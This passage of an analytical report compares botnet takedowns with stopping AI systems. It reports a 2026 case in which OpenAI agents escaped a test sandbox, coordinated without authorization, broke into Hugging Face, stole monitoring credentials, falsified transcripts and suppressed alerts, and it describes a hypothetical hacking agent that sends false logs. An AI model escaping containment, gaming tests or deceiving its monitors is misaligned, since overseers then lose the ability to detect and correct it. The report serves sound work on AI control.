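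The FBI's argument is reasonable for the days before 13 July, but it depended on a takedown being close, and nobody has shown that one was. REvil would have noticed if hundreds of victims had suddenly stopped negotiating, and a successful takedown might have protected many future victims. Helping victims covertly would have been harder than in the Emotet investigation, where Dutch police could warn companies one at a time.

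Withholding the key for another eight days after REvil disappeared is much harder to defend, because there was no longer a working network to disrupt, although the FBI may have expected the group to return. The key had to be tested, since a faulty decryption tool can destroy the data it is meant to recover, but the FBI could have done this while the agencies were still deliberating. Testing explains the delay only if the FBI waited for their decision before starting, which would have been a failure of planning. The agencies had apparently made sharing the key depend on the operation without deciding what to do if the operation fell through.

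### Japan's independent commission

Japan has tried to combine fast action with approval from outside the agencies that carry it out. Its Active Cyber Defense law passed on 16 May 2025 and takes effect in stages, with full effect by 2027, according to Baker McKenzie. Specially designated police officers may enter a computer involved in an attack, identify the malware and neutralize it when immediate action is needed to prevent serious harm. The military may also disable foreign servers that attackers are using, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*.

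An independent commission normally has to approve these actions first. In an emergency, the officers may act and notify the commission afterwards, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*, which describes the version the lower house passed. The same commission oversees the government's collection of internet data to find attackers. Security Affairs reported that this collection excludes domestic communications and the content of messages, partly because the constitution protects the secrecy of communications.

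PPD-20 also allowed notice after an emergency action, but the notice went to the president, who heads the branch that acted. Japan's commission is in a better position to criticize the police, and as a single standing body it should decide faster than several levels of committees. Notice afterwards is still a weak check, since the police have already changed the computer by then. The German draft law is stricter because a court must still confirm an urgent order.

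How often Japanese officials use the exception will matter more than how fast the commission works. The law limits police action to cases that need an immediate response, so officers could argue that many of those cases are too urgent for prior approval.

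## Stopping AI systems in 2026

Police and military commands need permission to act against a botnet because the infected computers belong to other people. An AI developer can switch off its own systems without asking anyone. Two American developers had to do so in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shut down a series of tests after its models broke into another company's systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cut off every customer from its two newest models because of a government order. Each company acted within hours of learning of its problem, but OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until more than eight days after its models first got in.

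### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that run commands and use software on their own) escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without authorization and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

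The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to get around the block on internet access and fails |
| 26 May | Agents succeed; around the same time, a team at OpenAI notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue |
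| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server and takes it offline |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| About 13 July | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, having already reported it to law enforcement |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises another alert |
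| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to shut down the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies realize that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The date when Hugging Face detected the intrusion is an estimate. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected it "earlier this week". Its later timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, puts the intruder's last recorded action at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after roughly two and a half days inside its systems. Detection therefore probably took about two days, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

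Neither company needed a court or a government to approve its response. Hugging Face revoked its own credentials and rebuilt its machines, and OpenAI stopped its own tests. OpenAI needed other companies' help only to clean up after the agents, which had stored files in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face went to the police as the victim of an unknown attacker, and did not have to wait for them before responding. It isn't clear when OpenAI informed any authority.

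Private companies' safety filters did hinder Hugging Face. It first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers with commercial AI models, but the filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from a hacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. A victim without the computers to run such a model would have lost more time.

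### What OpenAI missed before 19 July

OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. The company's first public statement (OpenAI, 2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is true but flattering, because the alert of 19 July came six days after the attack had ended and concerned what agents were by then doing to OpenAI's own computers. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

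The companies found the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI reported some stolen credentials to Hugging Face and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it would probably have traced the attack soon anyway.

OpenAI's shutdown thus did nothing to end the attack on Hugging Face. The attack ended because of Hugging Face's own response and because many of the agents' test runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not determine.

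OpenAI had several earlier chances to step in. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious network activity to the hacking test and saw that agents were using a shared server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of that server. The responders took it offline the same day, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the internet again. The managers responsible for incidents had not understood that the agents were working together.

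OpenAI's shutdown came 54 days after an internal team first noticed agents getting onto the internet, and none of the delay was due to waiting for permission. The staff on call could presumably have stopped the test in June, but they mistook an emergency for a strange test result. Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI could have started others with the same flaws.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It now plans to define which behavior staff must escalate and who can decide to pause or end a run. This is sensible because companies also take time to approve stopping a run, even if an engineer only has to find someone willing to halt expensive work.

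OpenAI is the only source for most of these dates. METR's investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover how OpenAI responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR found that, except where it noted otherwise, the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions. I still think the dates are credible, because a company inventing a timeline would probably have chosen one that made it look better.

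### From alert to shutdown

The shutdown began about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and one agent completed its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown began.

Five and a half hours is quick compared with botnet takedowns, but it was only the first step. OpenAI blocked the hacking test completely on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the family of research models mainly responsible, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running and shut that down too. OpenAI took ten days to find and stop every version of its own model, even though they were on its own computers and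 nobody was hiding them.

All of this depended on an alert, and agents can interfere with the records behind alerts. Botnet operators can also hide from the police, but they can rarely alter the evidence the police use. METR found that AI agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that a transcript showed one command where the agent had run another. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

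Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from isolated environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, preferably with outside researchers. It is currently hard to tell whether OpenAI was unusually slow, but the logs would show this if they recorded when each incident began, when staff noticed it and when they stopped it.

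### The lawsuit and the European investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack and sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). That was 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He is suing for public nuisance, a claim that states use against conduct that harms the community at large. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

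European regulators have taken longer. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month.

These delays don't show that a court would be slow in an emergency. The judge in the Coreflood case granted a restraining order in a day. OpenAI had already stopped its tests by the time the public heard about them, so a court had nothing urgent to do. The California suit is an attempt to prevent another incident.

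Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own timeline partly supports this, because its staff knew weeks beforehand that agents were getting past their restrictions. However, knowing that is not the same as expecting the agents to break into another company. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but a poor answer on foreseeability, since a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

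### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before the Hugging Face attack, the US government got a model taken off the market in an evening. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

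At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers the same day.

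The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. We don't know when officials received Amazon's findings, but if it was after the release, they assessed the problem and issued the order within three days.

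They could move this fast because so few people had to agree. The government used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. No judge reviews such a letter before it takes effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that this one had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but an "is informed" letter doesn't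 require their formal approval. Under Obama's 2012 directive on cyber operations, by contrast, any of several agencies could hold up an operation by objecting.

The legal basis was weaker than the speed of compliance might suggest. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists two grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
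- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it tell a company that specific exports need a license.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly all foreign nationals. It also raises the more basic question of whether anyone exported anything. A foreigner inside the United States receives an export only if a company "releases" technology to them, which has traditionally meant handing over something like source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work.

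The department could reply that a model's answers can give the technology away, because a rival can train its own model on huge numbers of them. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the regulations don't count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can laboriously work out the source code from it. I agree that the department's argument is weak for ordinary users, but it is stronger for a foreign lab that sends millions of questions.

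A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. Anthropic objected publicly but complied at once. It had little choice, because the letter set a 90-minute deadline and included criminal penalties.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Getting the models back took much longer than switching them off. On 26 June the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

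In between, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, warn it quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

It is unclear whether the emergency was real. Anthropic says that every model it tried, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone from this technique. These are Anthropic's own tests, but the government has published nothing to contradict them, and officials gave no details of the danger in their letter. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of distributing the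 model, so officials may have had worries beyond this technique. If they did, it is odd that a filter aimed at the technique helped to end the controls, unless the promises of closer cooperation mattered more.

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. The episode is a good argument for such a process, because the order applied to foreigners but cut off everyone. Asking the company first would have revealed this, as it would have with the No-IP seizure.

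Restricting customers' access also has no effect on what a developer does internally. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In July, a version of GPT-5.6 took part in the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI, during a test for which OpenAI had turned off some safeguards.

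### Machines that the developers controlled

OpenAI and Anthropic could act quickly because they controlled the machines their models ran on. OpenAI's agents sent commands to servers across the internet, but the models producing those commands ran in OpenAI's research environment. Ending a test run therefore stopped its agents wherever they had been active. A system running on machines its developer didn't control would be harder to stop.

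Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and could withdraw it there even though it did not own the machines. Greenberg Traurig warned Anthropic's customers that their own software, or a supplier's, might still be sending requests to the disabled models without anyone realizing it. This was a possible export-law concern for customers, but it could not undermine the shutdown, because every such request went to a service that Anthropic had already switched off. The volunteers fighting Conficker had no central service that they could switch off.

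## How long each stage took

Most botnet takedowns took months or years from the first investigation, and judges rarely caused the delay. By contrast, an AI developer that controls its own machines can stop a model within hours. The table compares 22 operations. "Unknown" means that the public record has no usable dates. Where the record covers only part of a stage, the cell shows a minimum or maximum.

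| Operation | Preparation | Approval | Execution | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Up to 68 days | About 2 weeks, no court | Within the same 2 weeks | New variant after 20 days |
| Waledac, 2010 | Months | Unknown | About 3 days | None seen in 6 months |
| Coreflood, 2011 | Unknown | 1 day | Same day | None seen in 4 months |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Unknown | Unknown | Days | Unknown |
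| No-IP, 2014 | Unknown | 7 days | 4 days | Microsoft returned the domains after 2 days |
| Avalanche, 2016 | Over 4 years | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kelihos, 2017 | At least 18 months | Unknown | 1 day to start, under a month for most computers | None seen in almost 8 months |
| VPNFilter, 2018 | 274 days | Same day | 1 day | Reported rebuilding after about a week |
| Joanap, 2018–19 | Unknown | Same day, four times | Over 7 months | Unknown |
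| Trickbot (Cyber Command), 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Still running 2 weeks later |
| Trickbot (Microsoft), 2020 | Unknown | Same day | 12 days for most servers | New servers within 12 days |
| Emotet, 2021 | 18 months to over 3 years | Same day for one US warrant | Unknown | Almost 10 months |
| Exchange web shells, 2021 | 38 days, including approval | At most 9 days | About 4 days | Unknown |
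| Cyclops Blink, 2022 | Over 23 days, including approval | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Qakbot, 2023 | At least 15 months | Under 1 day | 4 days to start | Under 4 months |
| KV Botnet, 2023 | Unknown | Same day | At most 8 weeks | Unknown |
| Endgame, first phase, 2024 | About 1.5 to 2.5 years | Unknown | Unknown | Under 12 months (Bumblebee) |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | Probably about a year | Unknown | 4 months | Unknown |
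| Lumma, 2025 | Unknown | A few days at most | At most 8 days | Under a year |
| Amadey and StealC, 2026 | Unknown | 1 day | 4 to 8 days | Under 5 months (StealC) |
| Sality, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Too early to tell |
| Gootloader, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Too early to tell |

### The longest stage

We know roughly how long preparation took for half of these operations, and in seven of them it took nine months or more. The FBI spent 274 days preparing to seize VPNFilter's domain and one day getting and using the warrant.

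The record shows how long a judge took to decide in ten cases. Eight of those decisions came within a day. The slowest, in the No-IP case, took seven days.

The short duration of warrants caused more trouble than the time judges took to approve them. The FBI had to renew its authorization repeatedly in the Kelihos and PlugX operations, and its Emotet warrant lapsed over a weekend. But the renewals came after the first action in each operation, so they did not delay it.

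Other approvals, such as treaty requests to foreign governments, can take much longer than a judge's approval. The table mostly counts that time as preparation, because investigators usually settled matters with foreign partners before filing the request that produced a dated document.

Execution took days when defenders could seize a domain or server that the whole botnet relied on, but months when each infected computer had to check in separately, as with PlugX.

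### What the quick cases had in common

The Exchange operation was the fastest for which we have a full set of dates, ending about six weeks after Microsoft first reported the attacks. The FBI had a list of known web shells, the servers were in the United States, and agents had tested the command that deleted the shells. In the VPNFilter case, the FBI knew which domain it wanted, and the registry was in Virginia. Coreflood's registries were also in Virginia, and the government had its substitute servers ready when the judge ruled.

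The slow cases lacked at least one of these advantages. Emotet's main servers were in Russia for much of the investigation, and taking down Avalanche required action in 30 countries. But even when the target is known and within easy legal reach, only the last step is fast, as the VPNFilter case shows.

The quick operations also had narrower goals. Neither the VPNFilter seizure nor the Exchange deletions fully secured the devices, so the comparison overstates how quickly investigators could have done a more thorough job.

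### What the dates leave out

Court papers show when an agent swore to an affidavit, but not how long drafting and internal review took. The judge may also have read a draft beforehand. "Same day" therefore covers only the court's formal part, which could have followed weeks of legal work.

The table also contains almost no failures. If a judge refuses a warrant or the police abandon a plan, there is usually no takedown to announce and little reason to unseal the court papers, so we can't tell how often judges refuse. The FBI's abandoned operation against REvil became public only because of the dispute over the Kaseya decryption key.

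Some successful takedowns stay secret too. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues studied police and government action against ransomware groups. They counted only takedowns of leak pages, where the groups publish stolen data, because police often don't disclose takedowns of the groups' other servers.

The cases that become public involve unusual targets. Meurs and colleagues studied 134 ransomware groups and found that those with more victims, and more large companies among their victims, were more likely to face action. Large groups may take longer to investigate, and they have more money to rebuild with. Times from famous cases may therefore overestimate how long it takes to act against a small botnet.

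### Waiting on purpose

Investigators often chose to wait when they could have acted sooner. The FBI waited for owners to clean their own Exchange servers. It probably timed the Kelihos takedown around an arrest, and it may have left VPNFilter's domain alone for weeks to keep watching the botnet.

Official guidance can also favor waiting. According to Wilde and Landi, Justice Department guidelines advise against using a warrant when less intrusive means exist, unless the warrant is immediately necessary to prevent injury to people or property. Police tend to time their action against services that sell website-flooding attacks for Christmas, because more people play online games then and attacks increase.

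Preparation times can therefore be much longer than investigators needed. But investigators sometimes had to wait, as the Dutch police did in the Emotet case.

The cases that became urgent better show how quickly a takedown can happen. The last stage took 14 days in the VPNFilter case and nine in the Exchange case, but both investigations were well advanced by then. No operation in the table with a known preparation time went from a newly reported threat to a court-approved takedown in less than 38 days.

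### How long takedowns last

The best measurements come from the market for "booters", which is easier to rebuild than a botnet. Booters are websites that rent out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic, for as little as a few dollars a month. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied an international campaign against them in *Assessing the Aftermath*. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. A second wave on 5 May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domains in the first. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered.

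The researchers worked with the police and ran the page that visitors to the seized domains saw, so they could count the customers who still came. They also combined four sources of data on attacks: two networks of decoy servers, alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and the booters' own weekly claims. They then compared the number of attacks each week with the number expected from earlier trends and the time of year.

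| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Booters that returned | 25 of 48 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for at most about six weeks | No clear effect |

A takedown can put a particular service out of business without reducing the harm for long. The booters that came back attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than before, and 23 of the first 48 never returned. But attacks recovered, partly because new booters opened. Two large existing booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks between them, survived both waves.

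Six weeks may overstate how long the takedown reduced attacks. Two of the four sources also showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown, so the holiday probably explains part of the fall. A seizure of 15 booter domains in December 2018 also reduced attacks for only a few weeks. Vu and colleagues note that police need evidence, legal procedures and paperwork to take down a site, while its operator can set up a new one within hours or days.

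Research on botnets found a similar pattern. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2015 study by Edwards and colleagues that measured spam from each internet provider before and after takedowns. Most takedowns had little remaining effect after six weeks, but the effects lasted longest when the takedown included a seizure. The two studies measured different crimes, so they don't support treating six weeks as a general rule.

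Ife and colleagues followed three malware operations that police and companies had targeted in late 2015. The researchers used a year of download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security products, sampled one day a week. After the takedowns, the operators moved their infrastructure or simply carried on.

Ransomware groups seem easier to stop for good. Meurs and colleagues collected the names of 12,250 victims from leak pages between February 2020 and March 2024 and compared them with 29 interventions, including arrests, sanctions and server takedowns. Twelve interventions came after the group had stopped or changed its name. In the other 17 cases, seven groups stopped, eight continued and two took a new name. Those that continued typically had fewer victims afterwards.

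Taking down the leak page appears to have helped. Five of the eight active groups whose page was taken down, with or without other measures, stopped, compared with two of the nine that faced only other measures. Nine of the 13 experts interviewed for the study had expected such takedowns to be merely symbolic.

The numbers are too small to be conclusive, and the study had no control group. It tested whether the number of groups that stopped was greater than zero, but some would have stopped without any intervention, since the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. Some groups in the study also had little time to reappear. LockBit, then one of the largest groups, lost its servers to an international operation in February 2024, weeks before the data ended. It returned within a week, and *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes it as still reviving repeatedly.

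Researchers disagree about whether police should strike more often. Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small interventions over a single large one, but their data don't include a direct comparison. The second wave against booters had little effect, which is evidence that a quick repeat may not achieve much, perhaps because the first wave had already driven out the less committed operators. More waves might eventually wear down the rest, and booter users did become more afraid of arrest.

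Results also depend on what researchers count. Woollacott (2026) reports in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* that DDoS attacks have become less frequent, partly because of police action, but more intense as attackers use very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers. A count of attacks would show an improvement but miss the increase in intensity. In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues propose grading each operation separately on its severity, its scope, how long its effects last and the signal it sends. There is still no standard measure. European officials told Wilde and Landi that they considered Emotet's absence of almost a year a success because they had expected it to return within months.

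### Did longer preparation buy longer disruption?

In the table, longer preparation tends to go with longer disruption, though only a handful of cases have both figures. The block on Conficker took less than three months to arrange, and Conficker's author responded 20 days later with a new variant. Emotet was investigated for at least 18 months before its takedown, and it stayed away for almost ten months. But Qakbot returned in under four months, even though its takedown had taken at least 15 months to prepare, and researchers reported new VPNFilter activity about a week after a nine-month investigation ended.

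The ransomware data also show no clear benefit from taking longer. Interventions that combined several measures came after an average of 604 days, compared with 197 for a server takedown alone, apparently counted from the start of the group's leak page. Three of the five groups that faced a combination stopped, as did two of the three active groups that lost only their leak page. The combinations targeted groups with about three times as many victims, which may have been harder to stop, so the extra time may still have helped.

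How investigators use the preparation time probably matters more than how long it lasts. The FBI spent a similar amount of time preparing its operations against Kelihos and Qakbot. Police arrested Kelihos's operator within days, and the botnet was still isolated almost eight months later, whereas Qakbot's alleged leader stayed free and the malware returned. Waiting for an arrest can therefore be worthwhile, although the botnet keeps harming victims in the meantime.

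## What the record predicts for a rogue AI

An arrest probably helped keep Kelihos down, but a rogue AI has no operator to arrest. It might also notice a takedown and respond within minutes. Botnets are still the closest precedent, and their record supports three different predictions about how quickly anyone could stop a rogue AI.

The most hopeful prediction is that approval will not be the obstacle. Judges usually decided botnet cases within a day. An AI spreading on its own would alarm officials more than any botnet has, so they would presumably hurry. Nobody seems to defend this view in full. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper. They suggest that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. But their paper is mainly about lesser emergencies, in which they think American officials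 could not cut an AI's power both quickly and lawfully.

The prediction is gloomier if it includes the months of work before a judge's decision. Botnet investigators spent those months finding servers, analyzing malware and testing files, and nobody would have done that work for an AI that escaped last week. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) cites the Coreflood and Waledac orders to argue that a fast judge cannot eliminate the time it takes to detect a threat and find a way to disrupt it.

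Courts may hardly matter, because the companies that host an AI can suspend its accounts and servers under their own terms of service. Colgan and colleagues lean toward this view, and see courts as the realistic route only if companies do not act voluntarily.

### Recognizing the emergency

An emergency speeds people up only after they agree that there is one. An exercise by RAND, an American research organization, shows how hard it could be to reach that agreement. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which 50 participants in total played senior members of the National Security Council. About a third of them were current or former government officials. In the first half of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the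 second half, set a week later, the participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The participants struggled most with not knowing who had attacked them. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If it was an AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks at once, which they could hardly seek while also trying to deter China. Some steps made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised.

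The exercise is weak evidence on timing, because its designers chose the one-week gap. It is better evidence of what experienced people think the government lacks. Participants doubted that the government could shut down selected systems instead of all of them, and said nobody had written a plan for doing so. They also expected to depend on AI companies for expertise and the owners of affected networks for information about what the AI was doing.

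A smaller incident might not reach the National Security Council. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Participants in separate exercises in Europe wanted governments to agree on such thresholds in advance, according to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after seeing their agents misuse a shared server. A faster court order could not have helped, because nobody thought one was necessary.

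The hopeful prediction is therefore right about judges, but it covers only a small part of the total time.

### Is an AI harder to map than a botnet?

Defenders could map botnets because malware behaves predictably. Conficker's algorithm fixed its domain names in advance, and Sality's protocol barely changed in two decades. A capable AI could change how its copies communicate as soon as defenders interfered, so a map might be out of date before anyone used it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that a hostile system could also leave dormant copies on other devices. Defenders would have to keep their restrictions in place until they had found and removed those copies, or the system could start again.

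However, the most capable AI models need specialized chips and a great deal of memory, while a botnet can run on old home routers, so authorities would have fewer places to search for a rogue AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes an optimistic case in which a rogue AI has reached only a few data centers, which authorities can easily find and shut down. In its pessimistic case, many copies run on consumer hardware or across a botnet, and tracking them down could be effectively impossible. Colgan and colleagues add that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a rogue AI are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. The pessimistic case will become more likely as smaller models improve.

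Some of the preparation that botnet takedowns required would also be unnecessary for a rogue AI. Investigators would not need to build a criminal case against an operator or wait for a suspect to travel, as the FBI probably did with Kelihos. If the AI came from a known developer, they could study the original model and the developer's logs, whereas botnet investigators often started with an unfamiliar file.

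Kelihos took 18 months or more, which is probably too pessimistic a guide for a rogue AI. A better guide is the 38 days between Microsoft's report of the Exchange attacks and the FBI's warrant, although the FBI spent most of that time waiting for owners to clean their own servers. But a rogue AI might move to other machines, unlike the web shells in the Exchange attacks, which stayed where the hackers had put them.

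### What companies can do without a court

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses in six steps, from most precise to most destructive. The last column adds the nearest precedent from botnet takedowns and the incidents of 2024 and 2026.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | OpenAI's missed warnings, 2026 |
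| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about | Microsoft's stolen Azure keys, 2024 |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or is compromised | Trickbot's hosting companies, 2020 |
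| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies | Someone misses a path, or the legal authority is unsuitable or untested | Conficker's registries, 2009 |
| 6. Cut the power | Utility or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI moves abroad | None |

Companies can carry out the first four steps without a court if they are willing and still control the machines. A hosting company can order its own staff to act faster than anyone can get a warrant, and it doesn't need proof of a crime. The last step is less effective than people often imagine, because data centers can run on backup power. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centers did so after losing their grid connection.

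Perez's study of past incidents gives the company-first view some support. Perez had two language models independently code reports of harm from AI systems. The system was stopped in only 241 of the 1,213 incidents analyzed. Companies chose to stop their own systems in 76 cases, and infrastructure providers such as cloud hosts cut systems off in another 34. Agencies accounted for 58 stops, courts for 41 and built-in technical cut-offs for 32. Companies were therefore behind at least 46% of the stops and courts behind 17%. The incidents are a poor sample of rogue AI, because most involved things like deepfakes and biased scoring, and only two systems resisted being stopped.

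Colgan and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which the early steps fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking, and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, creates credentials that nobody has on record, and sends the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version. Only the data center's operator can still switch it off, and if the operator refuses, someone must go to court to force a shutdown.

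A court could probably decide that case in a day or so once someone had identified the machines, but weeks pass before then while the firm trusts its logs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms to keep a rogue AI from acquiring resources. These checks would help against an AI that opens accounts under a false name, but they would not have caught the agent in the invented case because it used the firm's own verified account.

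One company's action may not be enough, either. Perez points out that an agent's program and the model it consults usually run on different firms' servers. If the program's host shuts it down, it can start again elsewhere. If the model's provider cuts it off, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. Stopping the agent quickly would therefore require several companies to act together, and botnet defenders often needed weeks to coordinate, even when everyone was willing.

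### Where the law fits badly

When a company refuses or cannot act, prosecutors would have to use laws written for human criminals. The remote-search warrant is the obvious tool, but Rule 41(b)(6)(B) covers only computers that someone has damaged without authorization. If a rogue AI had hijacked home computers, the warrant would apply about as well as it did to Kelihos. But an AI that had rented and paid for a server would be running there with the hosting company's permission, so it would not have damaged the machine in any obvious sense. Prosecutors could argue that it got that permission by lying about who it was, but the lie would not have damaged the server.

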